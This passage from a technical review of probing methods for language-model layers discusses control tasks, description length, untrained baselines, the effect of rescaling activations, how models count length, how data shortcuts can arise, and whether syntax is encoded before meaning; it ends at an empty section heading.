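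Word-level controls do not carry over directly to labels that belong to a whole response, but *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning leads to success when the researchers patch it into another run. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUROC with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5 7B.

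For word count in the nine-task study, a control could randomly assign "met" or "not met" to each combination of requested and actual length. With 20 possible values for each, there are 400 combinations, and the MLP probe might memorise the labels for many of them.

### Description length

Voita and Titov replaced accuracy with a measure of how hard a label is to learn from the activations. Suppose one person has the activations and the labels, and wants to send the labels to someone who has only the activations. Without a probe, each yes-or-no label takes one bit to send. A probe that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 reduces this to $-\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.15$ bits. But the receiver also needs the probe, and a complicated probe takes many bits to send.

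Their "online" version avoids sending the probe. The sender transmits a small first block of labels at full price. Both people train the same probe on it, use that probe to encode the next block, retrain on everything so far, and continue. With $K$ classes and the examples divided into blocks $B_1, \dots, B_S$, the total number of bits is

$$|B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{m \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_m \mid h_m)},$$

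where $|B_1|$ is the number of examples in the first block, $h_m$ and $y_m$ are the activation and label of example $m$, and $q_{j-1}$ is the probability given by the probe after training on all the blocks before $B_j$. If the activations contain a clear pattern, a few examples are enough to learn it, and later blocks are cheap. Two layers may both end up at 98% accuracy, yet have very different totals because one needed fifty times as many examples to get there.

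Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's data. The first number in each pair is for the real tags and the second is for the random ones:

| Layer | Accuracy, % | Online code length, thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. Code length also separated layers 1 and 2 consistently across five random seeds, whereas accuracy did not.

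Layer 1 ranks higher here, whereas Hewitt and Liang found higher selectivity at layer 2. Both methods correct the same weakness in accuracy, but they measure different things, so neither result settles which layer "has" parts of speech. Real tags are easiest to learn at layer 1, but random tags are harder to learn at layer 2 than at layer 1, which raises selectivity at layer 2.

In the nine-task study, accuracy looks flat across layers for some tasks. Description length would be particularly useful for these tasks, because it can still vary between layers when accuracy has reached its ceiling.

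### Baselines

An untrained network preserves much of the information in its input. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe on its output still reached 96.3% accuracy for parts of speech. The trained layers were only slightly better, at 97.2% and 96.6%. On a harder task, classifying the relation between two phrases, Voita and Titov found a larger difference at layer 1, with 75.2% for the trained model and 69.1% for a randomly initialized one. Comparison with an untrained baseline shows how much of a probe's accuracy depends on the model's training.

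Probing the initial vectors tests whether the information was available before layer 1. Ghosh and colleagues probed the last token of the prompt, whose initial vector contains nothing specific to the question, so the probe should perform at chance. They required an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.60 there and dropped one set of results that scored 0.634. The initial vectors of the tokens in a response are far more informative. Their average is roughly a list of the words used, which may be enough to recognise an angry comment.

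Ghosh and colleagues also trained a classifier on weighted word counts from the question alone. In 12 of 24 cases, the probe at its first informative layer was no better than this classifier, including 9 of the 11 cases with factual questions. Much of the early signal may therefore come from the wording of the questions.

A similar baseline, a linear classifier on word counts, would take little compute to run on the nine tasks. If each kind of response is a success as often as a failure across requests, this classifier can't detect whether a response matches its request, for the same reason that a linear probe can't when the two are only represented side by side. A score above 0.5 would mean that the swapped failures were not balanced.

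| Check | What it helps to rule out | Reported in the nine-task study? |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | the probe memorised the labels | no |
| Description length | similar accuracies hide a difference in difficulty | no |
| Untrained model | the architecture and the input suffice, without training | no |
| Initial vectors | the information was there before layer 1 | no |
| Linear and nonlinear probes | the result depends on one kind of probe | partly: the layer curves average the two |

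Rocchetti and Ferrara used what they call a null task to test whether each task's subspace is specific to instructions. They measured how strongly activations from open-ended text such as "What a beautiful", given without a chat template, project onto each subspace. This test can't show whether a probe has memorised its labels.

Averaging the accuracies of linear and nonlinear probes also hides any difference in the layers at which they succeed. An average above 0.9 means that both kinds are above 0.8, since accuracy cannot exceed 1, but one kind may have reached that level much earlier. Separate curves would show, for example, if the MLP probe succeeded at layer 2 on some task and the linear probe only at layer 10. Such a gap could mean that layer 2 contains the request and the relevant property of the response separately, and that the model has combined them by layer 10.

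These checks are feasible for models of this size. In their study of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5, Waldis and colleagues validated their probes with control tasks, nonlinear probes and description length. (None of them can show that a model uses what a probe detects, which takes an intervention on the activations.)

### Rescaling the activations

The most worrying evidence about layer rankings comes from a seemingly harmless change in method. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Bouwens studied four instruction-tuned models, including Mistral 7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The study collected residual stream activations for 215 prompts in 16 task categories and trained 128 linear probes across the layers, an average of 32 per model. The categories describe what a prompt asks for, so the results concern recognising a task, not judging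 whether a response fulfils it.

Some categories, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became decodable in earlier layers than others, and this order was broadly consistent across the models. The models differed more in their later layers. For example, accuracy dropped in Mistral, while confidence was more concentrated in Llama.

The default procedure standardised the activations, which normally means subtracting the mean of each entry and dividing by its standard deviation. Bouwens then repeated the analysis with raw activations and with each activation vector divided by its own length, and compared the resulting orders of the categories with the default order. The comparison used a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.287 for the raw activations and 0.101 for the vectors scaled to equal length. With 16 categories,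 correlations that small can easily arise by chance.

Standardising affects a linear probe's accuracy a lot when data are scarce, even though the probe could in principle make up for any rescaling of an entry by adjusting its weight. Activations in models of this size have around 4,000 entries, and Bouwens had about 13 prompts per category. With so many weights and so few examples, a linear probe can usually fit the training labels perfectly in many ways, and training typically favours solutions with small weights. Rescaling the entries changes which solution has small weights, and therefore the accuracy on new prompts. Dividing each vector by its length goes further, because it removes any information in the length.

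Sample size also limits comparisons between models. Bouwens calculated that, with 16 categories, the true correlation between two models' rankings must be about 0.65 for an 80% chance of detecting agreement. The paper therefore sorts categories into early, middle and late phases and makes no claims about their exact order.

*Where meaning lives* (2026) also finds that the layers in which properties of word meaning appear depend strongly on the method. It locates these properties by raw score and by selectivity, for words on their own and in a template sentence.

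The nine-task study has fewer tasks to rank than Bouwens had categories, so an exact order of tasks, from character count to topic, would be even harder to confirm across models. The coarser division into an early and a late group is more likely to hold under a different method, although Rocchetti and Ferrara did not report testing it under different scalings.

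## Why can length and format be read so early?

There are two main explanations for why probes succeed in early layers on tasks about length, format and word presence. These properties may take so little computation that a layer or two is enough. Or the data may contain shortcuts that let a probe predict the label without detecting whether the response meets the request. Both may be true, and how much each contributes can differ between tasks.

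### What a layer or two can compute

An attention step computes weighted averages of the vectors at earlier positions, which makes counting difficult. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) illustrates this by comparing a sequence with the same sequence written twice. Every token occurs twice as often in the doubled version, but the average is the same, so a transformer without any information about position can't tell the two apart. It can still compute proportions, such as the share of tokens that match the current one.

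A proportion is enough to recover a count if one of the tokens occurs exactly once. If attention is spread evenly over the marker that opens the assistant's turn and the $n$ tokens after it, the marker's share is $1/(n+1)$, which is 1/5 after four tokens and 1/21 after 20. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) mentions a related suggestion, that causal attention may reveal each token's position through a count of the tokens before it. The models in the nine-task study also build relative position into the attention step. The prompts for a given task are all about equally long, so a token's position in the whole sequence is also a good guide to the length of the response so far.

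The requests specify length in words or characters, not tokens. Word count is usually close to token count in short English sentences, because most common words are a single token. Counting characters takes more computation. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, which requires it to track the number of characters since the last break. Each token's initial vector already contains the token's length. In the first layer, a handful of attention heads, which attend to different positions in parallel, together estimate the count as the number of tokens times the average token length (about four characters), with a correction for unusually long or short tokens.

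Five heads in the first layer predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect prediction, and 11 heads in the first two layers reached 0.97. A linear probe on the residual stream after the second layer reached 0.985.

Even so, the count is approximate. When Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to predict the exact number of characters, the typical error was about five. That is accurate enough for the nine-task study, where the character-count options are at least 20 apart. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of five, a probe can distinguish 30 characters from 50 about 98% of the time, but 30 from 31 only about 54%.

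Open models seem to need a few more layers. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats the line-break experiment with seven of them. The best layer for reading the count ranged from 3 to 18, with a median of 6. In Llama 3.1 8B, $R^2$ peaked at 0.79 at layer 5. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found the peak at the same layer in the base version of that model, with an $R^2$ of 0.86. Line-break errors rose sharply when they removed three directions that contain most of the information about the count, but removing three random directions had little effect.

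A rough count may be available at earlier layers than the most accurate one, so a peak at layer 5 doesn't mean that layer 1 contains no length information. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) could already predict the length of whole responses well from the last token at layer 2 of Qwen2.5 7B.

JSON marks its structure with brackets and quotation marks. *Contextual Counting* (2024) describes a small transformer in which attention to delimiters gives tokens information about which region of the sequence they are in. The same kind of attention could determine whether a word in a JSON object is inside quotation marks. Checking a deeply nested object is harder, because the model has to track which brackets are still open.

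However, a probe may not need the full check. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. Some of the models first computed whether the number of swaps was even or odd. A transformer can do this in a fixed number of layers, however long the series is, whereas working out the full order took more layers for longer series. Checking JSON validity may also have an easy part. Many invalid responses are recognizable without parsing because they lack an opening brace or have an odd number of quotation marks. Rocchetti and Ferrara's example of a failure, `"Fur": black`, has no braces.

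Attention is almost exactly the operation needed to check whether a response contains a requested word. At the token "house" in a response, a head can attend to earlier copies of the same token, including the one in the prompt. A second attention step can then carry the result to later positions. This works less well for capitalised words and words split into several tokens, but two layers should usually be enough. Unlike counting, matching a word relates the response to the request from the first step.

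### Having a length and having the requested length

A probe can detect the length of a response so early because counting takes little computation. But the probes in the nine-task study had to detect whether the response was the requested length. For example, prompts might ask for 5 or 20 words and responses might have 5 or 20 words, with all four combinations equally common. The probe would then have to predict whether the two lengths match.

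| What the probe has to work with | Best accuracy of a linear rule |
|---|---|
| Length of the response | 50% |
| Requested length and actual length | 75% |
| Both lengths and their absolute difference | 100% |

Response length alone doesn't help predict failures here, as in the earlier example with 3 and 4 words. Given both lengths, a linear rule can predict a failure whenever the response is at least 10 words longer than requested. This rule is correct for both kinds of match and for long responses to short requests, but it misses short responses to long requests. No linear rule gets all four combinations right, so accuracy can't exceed 75%. The absolute difference between the two lengths separates matches from mismatches, since it is 0 for every match and 15 for every mismatch.

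The 75% limit applies only to this toy case, because real activations contain far more than two numbers and real datasets are rarely so evenly balanced. An MLP probe can also exceed the limit, since it can compute the difference itself. But the averaged curves for the early tasks are high enough that the linear probe must also score above 0.8. For the two length tasks, such a high linear score in the first layers suggests either that the model has already compared the length with the request or that the data contain a shortcut.

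A transformer can make such a comparison in two layers if it has been trained to. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) trained small networks to read a series of up to 20 tokens, reply with the same number of tokens and then stop. Two-layer transformers were right more than 99% of the time. At each step, they recomputed the difference between the two counts from the input, in effect adding 1 for each token in the original series and subtracting 1 for each token in the reply. Averaging these values still works, because the average is zero exactly when the sum is zero. The task is harder for a language model because the "4" in a prompt is a single token, which the model has to convert into something comparable with a count.

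In large language models, the comparison seems to come after the counting. Gurnee and colleagues found separate heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that compare the character count with the line width. Attention compares two vectors by multiplying their entries and adding up the products. If the model stored each length as a single number, this would multiply the two lengths, and the product would keep growing past the point where they are equal. Instead, the activations for different lengths lie along a curve that winds through several dimensions, a bit like a helix. The comparing heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which signals that the end of the line is near.

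*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) studied requests much like those in the nine-task study. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'", and replaced some of its activations with those from a prompt that asked for a different length. Information about the requested length reached the token after the number, "-word", at around layer 4. At layer 18, three heads compared this length with the current position in the sentence, and their combined output grew steadily as the sentence neared its end.

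Layer 18 is less than a quarter of the way through this 80-layer model. The same relative depth in Llama 3.1 8B would be around layer 7, which is early but after the first few layers. This estimate is rough because the models differ greatly in size, and the larger one may contain earlier comparisons that the experiment did not detect. Still, it is some reason to look for a shortcut when a linear probe classifies length requests almost perfectly at layer 1 or 2.

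### Same words, opposite labels

The two word tasks provide the clearest sign that the data affect the ordering. Rocchetti and Ferrara report these mean accuracies:

| Task | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word exclusion | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Word inclusion | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

If the same assumptions about the connector positions hold, accuracy after the response begins is about 0.98 or higher for exclusion but only 0.77 to 0.88 for inclusion. Exclusion is also in the early group and inclusion in the late one.

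This is strange because both tasks depend on whether a response contains a particular word, such as "dog". Any linear probe that detects inclusion becomes an equally accurate probe for exclusion if you flip the signs of its weights and its constant. If both tasks used the same pairs of words and responses, probe accuracy should therefore be the same for both at every layer, apart from any effect of writing "without" instead of "with" in the prompt. The tasks use the same words and types of text source, but they can pair requests with different responses.

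For inclusion, swapping responses between options works well. A sentence written to contain "dog" is a success for "dog" and a failure for "smoker", so a probe has to match the word in the response to the word in the prompt. For exclusion, swapping rarely produces a failure, so most of the failures probably came from another source. A likely one is sentences written to contain the forbidden words.

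If so, a probe could ignore the request entirely. The failures would all contain a word from the list, while most of the successes would be ordinary text without one. "The", "and" and "is" would not help, since they appear in almost any text, but the other 13 words are rarer. Suppose a probe is always right for those 13 and guesses for the other three. Its accuracy is

$$\frac{13 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.5}{16} \approx 0.91,$$

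which is enough to pass 0.9 without comparing anything to the prompt. The scenario is invented, but the probe in it needs only the identity of individual words, which is present in the initial vectors. The late position of word inclusion may then be the more accurate picture of how long it takes a model to match a word to a request.

Another possible explanation is that a model responds more strongly to a forbidden word than to a requested one, because instruction tuning has made the forbidden word unexpected. That would make violations of an exclusion request unusually easy to detect, even with perfectly matched data. Chance is a less likely explanation, since the gap is between 0.07 and 0.15 and has the same direction in all three models.

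To test whether exclusion is easier because of the model or the data, researchers could use the same words and responses for both tasks, changing only "with" to "without" and flipping the labels. If exclusion is still easier, the difference comes from the model; otherwise, it comes from the data.

Swapping is also a problem for JSON, but here a probe can validly ignore the request, because the label doesn't depend on comparing the request with the response (unless it also depends on the subject). The invalid JSON responses may also be so obviously broken that the task becomes trivial.

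### Finding shortcuts

Balancing successes and failures for each request doesn't rule out a shortcut. In the example with 5 and 20 words, if three quarters of the prompts ask for 5 words and each request still has as many failures as successes, most of the 5-word responses are successes and most of the 20-word responses are failures. Response length alone then gives 75% accuracy instead of 50%, and a linear rule that uses both requested length and response length gives 87.5%.

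A probe can also exploit differences in success rates between options. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes probes that predict which of five ingredients a language model will avoid in a given dish. At layer 8, accuracy was as high as 94% for one ingredient. But for each of the five, accuracy exactly matched that of always guessing the more common answer for that ingredient, so the probes had learned nothing about the dish. The best probe, at layer 24, beat this baseline by only 6.4 percentage points on average.

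Removing one shortcut may leave others. When Sahoo and colleagues restricted their reasoning questions to two datasets that both had four answer options, their probe was still nearly perfect, because the datasets also differed in vocabulary and style. Early accuracy is also not a reliable sign of a shortcut, since their probe relied on the source of the questions but was near chance in the early layers. They probed the last token of the input, where information about the rest of the question first has to arrive through attention.

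Control tasks would not catch these problems, because they test for memorisation and a shortcut is a real pattern in the data. More direct checks are available:

| Check | What would be suspicious |
|---|---|
| Run the model on the responses without the prompts, and probe it | Accuracy well above 50% on any task except JSON |
| Train a classifier on response length alone | Accuracy well above 50% on the length tasks |
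| Guess the more common label for each requested option | Accuracy above 50% |
| Take successes and failures from a single text source | A large drop in accuracy |
| Use near misses, such as 19 words for a request of 20 | A large drop in the early layers |

The last check tests how exact the early information is. Precision already appears to matter. Word count has a mean accuracy of 0.72 to 0.76, well below that of character count, even though words should be at least as easy to count. Word count probably scores lower because its options can differ by a single word.

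Early probes that fail on near misses might still be detecting a real but rough estimate of length rather than using a shortcut. Dunefsky and colleagues found that even Llama 3.1 70B, which almost always wrote sentences of the right length when the target was below 11 words, made larger errors as targets grew longer. If testing on near misses showed that word count could be read only from a later layer, the first layers would still contain approximate length, and the exact comparison with the request would happen in later layers.

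## Do other studies find form before meaning?

Years before the nine-task study, researchers reported that information about form appears in earlier layers of language models than information about meaning. In that older work, however, "form" usually means syntax, whereas the tasks that appear in early layers in the nine-task study concern length, JSON and the absence of a word.

### The order of tasks in BERT

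Language-processing software used to work in stages. One program labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on, the next worked out the grammatical structure of the sentence, and later ones dealt with parts of its meaning. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney and colleagues tested whether BERT's layers follow the same order. Each of their probes saw only the vectors for one or two short stretches of text and had to predict a label for them. Five of their eight tasks formed a clear sequence, from earliest to latest:

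| Task | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on |
| Constituents | the kind of phrase that a group of words forms |
| Dependencies | the grammatical link between two words, such as verb and subject |
| Semantic roles | who did something, and to whom |
| Coreference | whether two expressions refer to the same thing |

Both of their measures of depth gave this order in the 24-layer version of BERT, and the 12-layer version showed broadly the same one.

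Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?*, described a similar hierarchy but added surface features at the bottom, below syntactic features in the middle and semantic features at the top. Conneau and colleagues classified sentence length as a surface property, so an early word count matches the bottom of this hierarchy and isn't evidence about the syntactic level. Jawahar and colleagues also found that BERT needed deeper layers to track agreement between a subject and a verb that are far apart, so the depth of a syntactic property depends partly on how hard the sentence is.

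Tenney and colleagues' results also contain some evidence against a strict pipeline. For many tasks, most of the improvement came in the first seven of the 24 layers. They attributed this to shallow statistics, which are enough to guess many cases. BERT's initial vectors, which contain no context, were enough to identify the part of speech of 89% of words. Semantic information was also spread across most of the network, while syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers. For two of the semantic tasks, the probes kept improving through nearly all the layers. A task can therefore have a late average layer because performance improves slowly, even if it starts improving as early as on other tasks.

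Individual sentences didn't always follow the order either. In a sentence that began "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. They relabelled it as an organisation (the sports team) only after identifying it as the thing that someone "smoked". The model seems to have used information about who did what to whom to correct a simpler label.

Niu, Lu and Penn challenged the pipeline in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022). *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a systematic review of research on syntax in language models, cites that paper for the view that representations change gradually across the layers, in overlapping stages. The review contrasts this view with a strict pipeline of separate modules, for which it cites Jawahar and colleagues. The two sides are closer than this contrast makes them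 sound, because Tenney and colleagues based their order on averages over many sentences, and averages can differ consistently even when the underlying curves overlap for most of the network.

A bigger problem for the comparison with chat models is that BERT reads in both directions. When it processes "the", it can use the noun that follows, while a decoder-only model cannot. Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of model in *Holmes*, a benchmark that probes models for linguistic knowledge. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, bidirectional models won 52% of their comparisons and decoder-only models won 21%. The gap was largest for word structure and syntax. Even decoders with 70 billion parameters did not represent common words as consistently as bidirectional models with 110 million. The order of tasks in BERT is therefore only weak evidence about the order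 in Llama or Qwen.

### Sentences that share syntax or meaning

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, provide more direct evidence about current architectures. Their main model was DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, more than 80 times as many as the largest model in the nine-task study. They compared how the model represents sentences that share their syntax but not their meaning, or the reverse:

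| Sentence | Relation to the original |
|---|---|
| We must carefully observe the rules | original |
| We can barely see the stars | same syntax, different meaning |
| The rules must be followed with care | paraphrase |
| Debemos observar cuidadosamente las reglas | translation |

Gemini and ChatGPT wrote the English sentences. Filtering left 2,098 originals of six to ten words, each paired with another sentence that had the same syntax, and roughly 2,000 paraphrases.

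Acevedo and colleagues counted two sentences as having the same syntax if they had the same sequence of parts of speech, but sentences with the same sequence can differ in structure. In their example, a sentence about eating a mango with a spoon has the same sequence as one about liking the twist in a plot, though "with a spoon" modifies the verb and "in a plot" modifies the noun "twist". They checked examples of all 96 sequences by hand and found that each sequence tended to go with one structure.

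A sentence has one vector per token, so the researchers had to combine the vectors. One option was to concatenate those of the last few tokens (six for syntax, three for meaning), which keeps word order. The other was to average them, which loses word order.

They measured similarity without training a probe. Suppose that among the originals, the nearest neighbour of sentence 12 is sentence 80. If the model represents what the originals share with their partners, then partner 80 should also be close to partner 12. The similarity score averages over all such cases, in both directions:

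$$\text{Similarity} = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\left(\sum_{i,j:\,r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij} + \sum_{i,j:\,r^B_{ij}=1} r^A_{ij}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of sentences, $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of vectors, and $r^A_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are nearest neighbours in set $A$, 2 if they are second nearest, and so on. If the two sets are unrelated, the average rank is about $N/2$ and the similarity is 0. If the nearest neighbours always coincide, the similarity is almost exactly 1. The similarity can be fairly high even when neighbours match only loosely. A similarity of 0.7 means an average rank of $0.15N$, so with 2,000 sentences, a nearest neighbour in one set is on average about the 300th nearest in the other.

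In DeepSeek-V3, the similarity between sentences with the same syntax stayed above 0.7 at every layer with concatenated tokens and above 0.4 with averaged tokens. The similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and fell clearly only at the last layer. Averaging raised it, presumably because paraphrases put the same content in a different order. Randomly paired sentences had zero similarity at every layer.

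DeepSeek-V3 shows form before meaning in the sense that sentences with the same syntax resemble each other from the start, while paraphrases do not. But the early syntactic similarity may not require any parsing. A sentence's sequence of parts of speech can largely be worked out from its individual words, as the 89% accuracy from BERT's initial vectors suggests. Sentences with the same sequence also have the same number of words, and short words such as "the" and "we" can occur only in the same places. The researchers asked for paraphrases with different syntax and excluded pairs with too many words in common, which made the paraphrases less alike at the start. Some of the gap in the early layers would therefore appear in any model that starts from individual words.

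Acevedo and colleagues repeated the analysis on two much smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma 3 12B. The syntactic curves were very similar to DeepSeek-V3's. Paraphrase similarity again peaked in the inner layers of both models, but in Gemma it peaked much earlier and then dipped to its lowest value in the network. Such a large difference between two models of similar size is a reason not to associate meaning with a particular relative depth.

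### Removing syntax and removing meaning

To test whether syntax and meaning are separate, Acevedo and colleagues tried to remove each one from the vectors. They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech and called the result a syntactic centroid. The sentences have different meanings, so the differences should roughly cancel out and leave what the sentences share. For a semantic centroid, they averaged the vectors of a sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. Neither centroid included the original sentence. They then subtracted from each sentence vector $X$ its projection onto the centroid $S$:

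$$X \to X - \frac{X \cdot S}{|S|^2}\,S$$

For example, if $X = (3, 4)$ and $S = (2, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$, which has no component in the direction of $S$.

Removing the syntactic centroid greatly reduced the similarity between sentences with the same syntax, and removing the semantic centroid greatly reduced the similarity between paraphrases, mainly in the middle layers. Removing centroids computed from unrelated sentences usually had less effect, but in the middle layers, removing an unrelated syntactic centroid from the concatenated vectors also had a strong effect, which the researchers did not explain.

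Removing information about meaning left syntactic similarity largely intact, lowering it no more than removing the meaning of an unrelated sentence did. But removing information about syntax clearly lowered the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the central layers, although less than removing meaning did. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that some syntactic information, such as a noun's position relative to the verb, also matters for meaning.

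However, their other test points the other way. They trained a linear probe to identify a sentence's sequence of parts of speech, and separately measured how often the correct paraphrase was among the three sentences with the most similar vectors. The best layers of DeepSeek-V3 gave these results:

| Component removed | Accuracy on parts of speech | Correct paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|
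| None | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Meaning | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Syntax | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Here, removing syntax made paraphrases slightly easier to find. The same happened in Qwen (from 0.91 to 0.92) and Gemma (from 0.55 to 0.64). This makes sense, because a sentence and its paraphrase differ in syntax, so removing it should make them more alike. These are single runs, but all three models agree on the direction. Whether meaning depends on syntax in these vectors therefore seems to depend on how one measures it. (The fall to 0.10 is also partly built into the method. The researchers used each sentence's true sequence to choose which direction to remove, which lowers the probe's score for the right answer in particular.)

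The asymmetry can't show that the model needs syntax to work out meaning, so it doesn't help establish the layer order. Acevedo and colleagues altered the vectors after the model had computed them and did not run the remaining layers on the altered versions. An effect at layer 30 therefore reflects how the two kinds of information overlap at that layer and doesn't show which one the model computed first.

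They also measured how much of each vector's squared length the centroids account for. The syntactic share was larger than the semantic share in the initial layers and smaller in the central layers. Together the centroids accounted for at most about 40% in the central layers, so most of each vector is something else, or is syntax and meaning in a form that simple averages miss. In Pythia-6.9B, a model with public snapshots from its training, the syntactic share was as high as half very early in training, while the semantic share built up later. Form seems to come before meaning in training as well as across the layers, but neither finding implies the other.

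### Where syntax is easiest to read

Graichen and colleagues collected 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models, published up to July 2025. For 56 of the probing studies, they could tell where in the network the probes detected syntax best. This was most often in the middle layers.

This fits Jawahar and colleagues' hierarchy, but not a simple rule that form comes first. If syntax is easiest to read in the middle of the network, it peaks in the same region as paraphrase similarity does in DeepSeek-V3. The review also counts peaks, and a probe that peaks in the middle can already do well at layer 2. Graichen and colleagues note that the studies typically describe syntax as encoded in the middle layers in a way that is "stronger, rather than exclusive". They add that the boundary between "middle" and "upper" layers varies between studies and is somewhat subjective.

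The number of studies makes the evidence look broader than it is. BERT accounts for 30% of the results in the whole database, or 58% with its variants included. More than two thirds of the articles tested only English. Many of the studies that agree on the middle layers may therefore have measured much the same model in the same language.

Syntax can also be read from the last layer. For *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues trained linear probes on the last layer of 59 models, using 208 datasets. The probes did better on word structure and syntax than on meaning, reasoning or the structure of longer texts. If models computed form early and then discarded it, the probes should have done worse on form than on meaning. The researchers suggest that form is easier because it often depends only on neighbouring words, as when "the" makes it likely that "man" is a noun.

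The scores are not a clean comparison of form with meaning, because the datasets differ in difficulty and in the number of possible labels. Some of the categories are also debatable. For example, the benchmark counts the tense of a sentence's main verb as meaning, as Conneau and colleagues did, but it could equally be called grammar. These problems do not affect the narrower finding that syntactic information is still present at the last layer, which one would expect given how the residual stream accumulates information.

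### Facts, emotions and reasoning

Unlike the studies so far, which compare syntax with meaning, *Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares different kinds of meaning. They proposed that models handle simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers, and called the depth at which a concept becomes readable its "concept depth". They trained linear probes on each layer of nine models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their nine datasets cover facts, emotions and reasoning, with yes-or-no labels.

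| Pattern across the layers | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Readable in shallow layers | common-knowledge claims; hate speech |
| Sudden rise in intermediate layers | locations of cities; two sets of film reviews; sarcastic headlines |
| Harder throughout | a more difficult set of factual statements; questions that need several unstated steps; whether a coin is still heads up |

The film review results match the nine-task study, in which sentiment also peaked after the first layers. The hate speech results match less well, because those probes levelled off in the initial layers, with accuracy of up to 0.8, whereas toxicity was one of the late tasks in the nine-task study. This may be partly because hate speech often contains recognisable words, so a probe needs little context. The labels also differ, since Jin and colleagues' probes only had to classify a comment, while those in the nine-task study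 had to predict whether a comment was as toxic or as harmless as the prompt had requested. Accuracy can also level off early and still peak slightly higher much later.

Jin and colleagues used two measures of depth. If $\alpha_i$ is the accuracy at layer $i$, $d$ is the number of layers and $\beta_i = \alpha_i/\alpha_{i-1}$, they define a jumping point and a converging point as

$$J = \min\left\{\tfrac{i}{d} : \beta_i \ge 1.1\right\}, \qquad C = \max\left\{\tfrac{i}{d} : |\beta_i - 1| < 0.03\right\}$$

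The jumping point is the first layer where accuracy rises by at least 10% over the layer before. It measures how abruptly accuracy rises, and it can mislead about when a task becomes readable. In the invented curves for tasks A and B above, A rises from 0.78 to 0.91 at layer 2 and B rises from 0.55 to 0.62. Both tasks jump at layer 2, although B does not pass 0.9 until layer 5. A task that starts at 0.92 has no jumping point, because a 10% rise would take its accuracy above 1. The jumping point would therefore be a poor measure for the early tasks in the nine-task study.

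Jin and colleagues describe the converging point as the layer where accuracy levels off. But their formula, as written, gives the last layer where accuracy changes by less than 3%. For both invented tasks, that is layer 8, the final layer, even though accuracy on task A changes little after layer 2. They may have computed the converging point differently from how they wrote the formula.

Small datasets add noise to both measures. The coin-flip set has 500 examples, 100 of them for testing, so the standard error of an accuracy near 0.6 is about 0.05. A rise from 0.55 to 0.61 would count as a jump, but it is only slightly larger than that error.

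The claim that complex concepts need deeper layers also depends on how one defines complexity. Jin and colleagues estimated each dataset's difficulty by testing three other language models on it. They report that these scores correlate significantly with the probe results. Yet they put the second and third hardest datasets for those models, common-knowledge claims (about 65% correct) and sarcasm (about 66%), in the "easy" group. They assigned datasets to that group partly because probes succeeded on them in early or middle layers, so the finding that easy concepts appear in shallower layers is partly true by definition. Accuracy on the reasoning tasks peaked in the middle layers and then fell, so those tasks did not need especially deep layers either.

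Two of their other results suggest that a concept does not have a fixed depth. Accuracy levelled off earlier in larger models within a family, with some exceptions. In Gemma 2B, it levelled off later when the researchers put a meaningless string such as "aaa" before the text or reduced the model's weights to 8-bit precision, although neither change makes a film review more complex. Bouwens later found that even rescaling the activations can reorder task categories.

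### Which part of the ordering recurs

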